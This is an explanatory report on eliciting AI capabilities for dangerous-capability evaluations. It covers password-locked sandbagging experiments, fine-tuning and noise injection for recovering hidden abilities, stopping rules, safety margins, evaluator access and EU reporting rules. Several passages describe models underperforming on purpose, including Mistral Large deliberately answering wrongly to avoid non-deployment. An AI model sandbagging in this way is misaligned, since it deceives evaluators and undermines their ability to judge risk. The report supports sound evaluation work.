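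These gains may come from closing an elicitation gap rather than from teaching, since even an honest model can have such a gap. The Llama model also gained 10 points on the reasoning questions after training on a single programming solution. It is unlikely to have learned the answers from a piece of code, so the demonstration more likely improved a general habit, such as working through a problem carefully or presenting the answer correctly. The gain is useful for assessing a claim of inability because it shows that the original score was too low, and it is misleading only as evidence that someone had hidden the ability.

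The distinction between teaching an ability and revealing one matters more for some claims than for others. If the claim is about an attacker who can retrain the model, an ability that testers can easily teach it counts, because the attacker could teach it too. OpenAI's gpt-oss study concerned such attackers, so it didn't need to separate the two. If the claim is about customers who can change only the prompt, or about what the model might do by itself, counting a taught ability would overstate the model's capabilities.

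Testers can limit how much fine-tuning teaches a model by using very few demonstrations. Suppose they train the model from the software example on four worked solutions to practice tasks, and its score on the 40 test tasks rises from two to 20, across many kinds of flaw. Four solutions contain too little information to teach all of that, so the model probably had most of the skill already. If it needs 2,000 solutions and improves only on the kinds of flaw they cover, it probably learned the skill from them. The number of examples is an imperfect guide, though, because the models in the MMLU experiment needed a few hundred demonstrations to show an ability they certainly had.

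A separate test set helps only if its tasks differ enough from the training tasks that the model can't succeed by copying. In the noughts and crosses evaluation, an opponent that varied its moves would have exposed the problem. But the more the tasks differ, the more room a model has to underperform only on the test. Redwood points out this trade-off, and no choice of tasks removes it entirely. Testers can report results separately for tasks close to the training examples and for more distant ones. A large gain on the close tasks and none on the distant ones could mean that the model learned a narrow skill or that it was sandbagging selectively.

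Giving the same training to a model known to be honest provides a baseline. If the suspect model gains 40 points on a task and the honest one gains 10, ordinary improvement is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The auditors made this comparison using Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison helped but did not settle every case, because honest models varied in how much they gained. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. Someone who needs only a good upper estimate of a model's ability can train every model and use the higher score, without knowing why it rose.

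### Why natural abilities may be harder to recover

Fine-tuning probably looks more effective on models with planted abilities than it would be on an ability that nobody hid on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of their models to do the task well when the password was present, so those models had already learned to give good answers, even though they gave bad ones without it. In an ordinary model, the ability may be spread across skills that it has never combined to do the task. Greenblatt and colleagues expect that such a model might need many more demonstrations, and they consider their results less informative about accidental elicitation failures than about deliberate sandbagging. Most low scores that testers have to explain today are probably accidental.

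The hiding was also easy to disrupt. On two of the four tasks, even training on the weak model's answers slightly improved the scores, although those answers were no better than the locked model's own. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found that the locks behaved much like a switch with a threshold. Without any training, they recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models by changing one component of the models' internal activity to match an honest reference. A natural failure may not depend on such a simple mechanism. The component that had to be changed was different for models that underperformed because of prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

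Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether the timing of the lock mattered by training very small models, with 18 million weights, to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. They added the lock to some models after ordinary training and included it from the start in others. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though still not many examples. This suggests that an ability hidden during a model's main training is harder to recover, but models this small are a weak basis for predicting how much harder it would be in a large one.

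Researchers can also plant only abilities they already know how to bring out, because they have to measure the model's score with the password. The experiments do not measure abilities that appear only with new tools or further teaching either.

The small number of models is another limit. Recovering the ability in both of two models with planted abilities shows, at 95% confidence, only that *e*, the chance of missing an ability, is below 0.78 for models like them. Redwood thinks a few varied tests can still provide fairly strong evidence, because they would support a theory that already predicts success. The theory is that fine-tuning should remove underperformance whatever its cause, provided the training signal penalises it. Fine-tuning also worked on the more resistant models in *The Elicitation Game*, which fits that prediction.

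Some evidence comes from a model that no one had trained to underperform. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral Large arithmetic problems and a set of files. According to one file, the model would not be deployed if it did too well. The model solved only 66.6% of 30 problems, and it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was giving a wrong answer on purpose. The researchers then made small random changes to its weights, which should disrupt deliberate underperformance more than arithmetic. Two of the altered versions solved all 30.

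Tice and colleagues tried about 500 altered versions, but luck is unlikely to explain the perfect score. A model with a two-thirds chance of solving each problem would solve all 30 about five times in a million, so the chance of at least one perfect score in 500 tries is about 0.3%. Because the method needs no demonstrations, it is useful for tasks that people cannot do well. However, when Taylor and colleagues tried a similar method on Cedar and Oak, scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were hiding an ability and 4% on tasks where they were not. The difference was too inconsistent to identify the hidden abilities reliably, and one correct demonstration had recovered far more of them.

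## Deciding when the effort has been enough

METR had access to OpenAI's o1 for ten days in 2024, which was too short to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. A little work on the scaffold had raised the scores substantially, and the access ended before METR could find out how many of the remaining failures were fixable. More time might not have removed all of them. For earlier models, one METR researcher estimated that a little effort would have fixed about half of the failures METR calls spurious.

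Testers with more time have to choose when to stop, since each further attempt costs money and may delay a release.

### Rules for when to stop

Testers can define enough effort as matching the labour, money and time available to the people the claim is about. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It describes the outsiders who might try to steal a model's weights as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A developer that used the same description for misuse would know roughly how strong its testing team had to be.

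The main difficulty is that testers often have weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available. Testers can partly compensate with advantages attackers lack, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, but it is hard to say how many months of an attacker's work such an advantage replaces. The rule also sets no target when the concern is what the model might do by itself.

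Another option is to stop when further changes no longer raise the score on the development set. This uses evidence about the model being tested, and under this rule METR would have continued working on o1. But a plateau may only mean that the team has run out of ideas.

Small gains are also hard to detect. If results vary between runs as much as in Liu and Han's scaffold tests, the score on a single run of 40 tasks has a standard deviation of about 1.6 tasks. A change that lets the model solve one more task on average will often look useless. A team that rejected five such changes might believe it had reached a plateau, when together they could have added as many as five solved tasks. Repeating runs and trying several changes together reduce this risk.

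A second team may have ideas the first lacked. In its example protocol for testing autonomous abilities, METR asks whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's test score. Having a second team try gives a better answer than asking the first team to guess. To keep the comparison fair, the second team can work on the development set for a fixed time and then run its best set-up once on the test set.

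If the second team finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the team is. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a large gain remains. If the team would find such a gain half the time, its failure lowers the chance to about 18%. If it would find the gain nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 4%. A second team also costs money and requires giving more people access to an unreleased model.

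The easiest rule to apply is to have evaluators record their own judgment. METR asks them to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough. The first declaration covers only known methods. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week, and it doesn't expect evaluators to rule this out.

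An inexperienced team could honestly sign that declaration because it knows few methods. METR therefore suggests checking the declarations later, against a second team's results and the model's eventual performance. It also recommends trying the whole procedure on a familiar model, such as GPT-4, to see whether the score is reasonable. A trial on a password-locked model would be a harder test, but METR doesn't require one.

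Testers can combine these rules. For example, they might first decide which attacker to model, then work until the score levels off at that attacker's budget, and pay for a second team only if the result is close to the danger threshold.

### Adding a safety margin

Under METR's protocol, evaluators apply a safety margin by adjusting the measured score for whatever the planned action makes possible, such as fine-tuning by others once the weights are public. They then compare the adjusted score with the threshold.

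Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such improvements in 2023, the compute-equivalent gain. Eli and Joel, who studied how these gains grow over time as part of the organisation SaferAI's work on risk assessment, define it as the multiplier on training compute that would give the same performance without the improvement:

compute-equivalent gain = training compute needed to reach the score without the enhancement ÷ training compute of the model with the enhancement

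Suppose a model scores 30% alone and 40% with a better scaffold. If it would have needed ten times as much training compute to reach 40% without the scaffold, the compute-equivalent gain is 10. The AI Security Institute cites research that puts the compute-equivalent gains from elicitation at between 5 and 20.

To use that range as a margin, testers have to convert it back into points on their own test. Multiplying training compute by 5 is about 0.7 of a tenfold increase, and multiplying it by 20 is about 1.3. The margin therefore depends on how quickly the score rises with training compute:

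| Rise in score per tenfold increase in training compute | Margin for a gain of 5 | Margin for a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 7 points | 13 points |
| 30 points | 21 points | 39 points |

The same multiplier gives a margin three times as large on the second test. A multiplier measured on one task may also be wrong for another, because enhancements help some tasks more than others. For example, a calculator can greatly improve a model's arithmetic without improving its essays.

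The gains from separate enhancements can't always be multiplied together. Two enhancements that each multiply the equivalent compute by 5 would together multiply it by 25 if their effects were independent, but by only about 5 if both corrected the same weakness. Testers who have already added a good scaffold would also count its benefit twice if they then applied a multiplier that included scaffolding. Eli and Joel say that researchers need to find out how well enhancements combine. They describe their estimates as very rough, partly because the estimates rest on an ill-defined "average task". They recommend measuring gains directly on tests of dangerous abilities.

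A margin based on the same tasks avoids some of these difficulties. Testers can rerun an older model with the best methods available six months after its original test to see how far its score has risen. METR also looked six months ahead in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It used its experience with earlier systems and the trend in models' time horizons to try to set an upper limit on the capabilities that OpenAI might reach in that period. A conclusion based on such a forecast applies only until the forecast period ends.

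The margin also has to allow for random variation in the score. If a safety argument requires 95% confidence that the score is below a threshold, METR's protocol requires the whole 95% confidence interval to be below it. If the interval includes the threshold, evaluators either run all the tasks again or treat the model as having crossed it. They have to correct for repeated checks, because each one is another opportunity to stop on a lucky result.

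If the margin is too large, every model fails the test and it becomes useless. METR suggested in 2024 that a model scoring below one hour on its time-horizon measure was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe. The strongest current models have time horizons of many hours, so that limit can't be used to rule out the risk from them. METR defended cautious limits because a developer whose model crosses one can pause and design a better test instead of immediately adopting expensive safeguards. It also warned that developers would be under pressure to design the new test to give the result they wanted. A developer has less room to do this if it fixes the margin before seeing the score.

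### Time, money and access

METR designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. It recommends a compute budget of at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. For a task that takes an expert eight hours at $100 an hour, that is at least $1,600 per run. With that minimum budget, running 40 such tasks four times each could cost up to $256,000, before staff costs.

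Outside evaluators typically get days instead of weeks to test a model, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Commission's Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and test methods.

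According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's published results for the same model mention flexible token limits in the cybersecurity tests and scores based on five attempts in some of the tests on biological and similar weapons. Readers can tell from this that Anthropic varied the elicitation budget, but outside evaluators with less than a week would have struggled to check whether it had varied the budget enough.

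The kind of access matters as well as the time. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information they receive | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the replies, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see some internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
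| AL3, white-box | Examine the internals fully and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

An evaluator with AL1 access can still do useful work, especially on a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and has its filters switched off. But fine-tuning, the most reliable way to recover planted abilities, requires AL3 access. An evaluator with less access therefore has weaker evidence for claims about attackers who can fine-tune the model.

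Developers have reason to limit evaluators' access, since an evaluator could leak trade secrets or misuse a model that never refuses, and supervising evaluators takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, and interfaces that allow deeper tests without handing over the weights. They base this partly on practice in other industries, but acknowledge that some tools for protecting secrets are still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably on a large scale.

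### What the rules require

The Code of Practice is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying rules, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

The European Commission's Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art elicitation. They must also give evaluation teams enough compute for long runs and repeats, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the score. When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must add a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

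The developer then sends a report to the EU's AI Office. The report has to explain how the developer elicited the model's abilities, how large the margins are, and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate the safety argument. Those conditions could be used to decide when the argument has expired.

The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are a fairly weak check, because if refusals spoiled 10% of the runs, the chance of including a spoiled run would be only 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples.

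The Code gives no number for the margin and no point at which elicitation may stop. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, beyond best practice, so the standard rises as methods improve. The introductory principles, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, make an exception for a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

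Developers must also bring in independent evaluators, unless they can't find qualified ones or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify as similarly safe, a model must score no higher than the earlier model on light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and meet other conditions. Poor elicitation on those benchmarks could therefore let a model avoid the outside tests that might have exposed the problem. The Code calls for a wide safety margin in this comparison too.

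Companies have their own rules, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its score applies to an older version.

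Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written commitments, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition. Without a number, nobody can check whether a model's score plus its margin is below the threshold, so it is hard to judge whether elicitation was sufficient. However, a company may test more carefully than its written commitments suggest.

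California's SB-53 law requires large developers to publish such documents and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A promise to elicit "as appropriate" would be especially hard to enforce.

### How much effort the stakes justify

Some researchers object that no amount of testing can prove that a model lacks a capability. This defeats a claim about the limit of what the model can do. It is a weaker objection to a claim about what named attackers could get the model to do with a fixed budget by a fixed date, because those attackers can't try everything either.

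Others expect little benefit from further elicitation once a developer has trained a model well. METR's results with GPT-4 and with different scaffolds support that view, but o1's improvement and UK AISI's tests with larger budgets count against it. Testers can reasonably expect a small gap on familiar tasks with a set-up they have already refined, but they still need to check, particularly with a new type of model.

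A third view is that the effort should depend on the possible harm. The Code's principles call for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. Suppose another month of testing would cost $500,000 and reduce the chance of a missed ability from 4% to 2%. If safety is the only consideration, the extra month is worth the money when a missed ability would cause more than $25 million of expected harm, since 2% of $25 million is $500,000.

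For harm in the billions, the same calculation would justify many rounds of testing. But the developer can instead treat the model as though it had the ability and add safeguards. Once adequate safeguards cost less than the next round of tests, they are a better use of the money, and the developer can stop testing without having concluded that the model is incapable.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a new model while keeping the weights private. It tests the model on 40 tasks that involve finding and exploiting software flaws, and sets the danger threshold at 20 tasks solved. It assumes the attackers are three experienced programmers with $10,000 to spend on 200 targets, or $50 per target. It runs each task four times and averages the results to get every score.

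| Stage | Spending limit per run | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| First test | $5 | 4 |
| After fixing spurious failures | $5 | 9 |
| With ten times the budget | $50 | 12 |
| After fine-tuning on similar tasks | $50 | 13 |

Repairing faults more than doubled the score, so the first result was a poor measure of the model's ability. Increasing the budget tenfold raised the score by three tasks, or 7.5 points. That is far above UK AISI's limit for a plateau, so it doesn't suggest that the curve has levelled off. Fine-tuning added one task, which could be due to chance. This small gain is somewhat reassuring if the developer used correct demonstrations and the same method had recovered planted abilities in other models.

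The developer now adds a margin to the score. If scores vary between runs as much as they did in Liu and Han's tests, the average of four runs has a 95% range of about 1.6 tasks either way, which the developer rounds up to two. It adds three more tasks to allow for better scaffolds, because its previous model gained three on this test in the six months after release. The adjusted score is 13 + 2 + 3 = 18, just below the threshold.

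This supports the actor claim that, until April 2027, these programmers could not get the model to solve half of such tasks by spending $50 on each target. The adjusted score is only two tasks below the threshold, so the developer should pay for a second team before relying on the claim. If that team raises the measured score by three, the adjusted score becomes 21 and the claim fails.

The claim does not cover the same programmers if they spend all $10,000 on one target, which is 200 times the tested budget, or about 2.3 tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase added three more solved tasks, the measured score would rise from 13 to about 20, and the adjusted score to about 25. The score might level off before then, but the developer has no evidence that it would. Running the 27 unsolved tasks once with a limit of $500 per task would cost at most $13,500 and would show whether the score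 was still rising.

The claim also doesn't cover people who obtain the weights and continue training the model. It could expire early if the price of using the model fell. At a tenth of the current price, $50 would buy as much computation as $500 does now, and three more solved tasks would raise the adjusted score to 21.

The developer could reasonably release the model with monitoring that detects heavy spending on a single target, and retest it by April or after a large price cut. It should not describe the model as harmless, because the model already solves about a third of the tasks and attackers who can choose their targets will prefer ones with similar flaws. The threshold of 20 is acceptable only if the developer accounted for this when setting it.

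### What the report should disclose

Readers can check a decision that the effort was enough only if the report describes how the testers reached it. VERSIO-AI, Gringras and Salahshoor's checklist for studies that test an existing model on a practical task, covers the set-up details that they found papers often leave out.

The AI Security Institute's checklist covers the experiment itself, including choosing a suitable baseline, running a pilot study and preventing test answers from leaking into the development work. Its researchers also report changes that didn't help, which saves colleagues from repeating them. Those failed changes are also part of the evidence for a claim that a model can't do something.

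*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) recommends that evaluators register their goals, design and analysis plan before they begin, and explain any later departures. It takes this practice from fields such as medicine, where researchers have a motive to report only favourable results. In a test for dangerous abilities, the favourable result is usually a low score. A developer could keep eliciting while the score was low and stop as it approached the threshold. Registering the stopping rule in advance would make this visible. *PREP-Eval* allows evaluators to revise the plan, which suits elicitation because failed runs often suggest new things to try.

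Taken together with METR's guidelines and the EU Code, these sources suggest that a report on a low score should contain:

1. The claim, including the actor, the budget and the expiry date.
2. The exact model version, the dates of testing, and whether refusals and filters were active.
3. The prompts, reasoning mode, tools, scaffold, token budget, number of runs and scoring rule.
4. The first score and the score after each change, including changes that failed.
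5. The reason for each remaining failure, with a random sample of transcripts.
6. How the testers kept the development and test sets apart.
7. Who did the testing, how long they had, and what access they received.
8. The threshold, safety margin and stopping rule, when the testers chose them, and any later departures from the plan.
9. The evaluators' declarations, and the result of any attempt by another team to beat the score.

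Some of these details, such as a scaffold that makes the model better at finding software flaws, could help an attacker. The developer can leave them out of the public version and give them to a regulator or an independent evaluator. The developer should then state in the public version who has seen the full record, so that readers know whether anyone outside the company has checked it.
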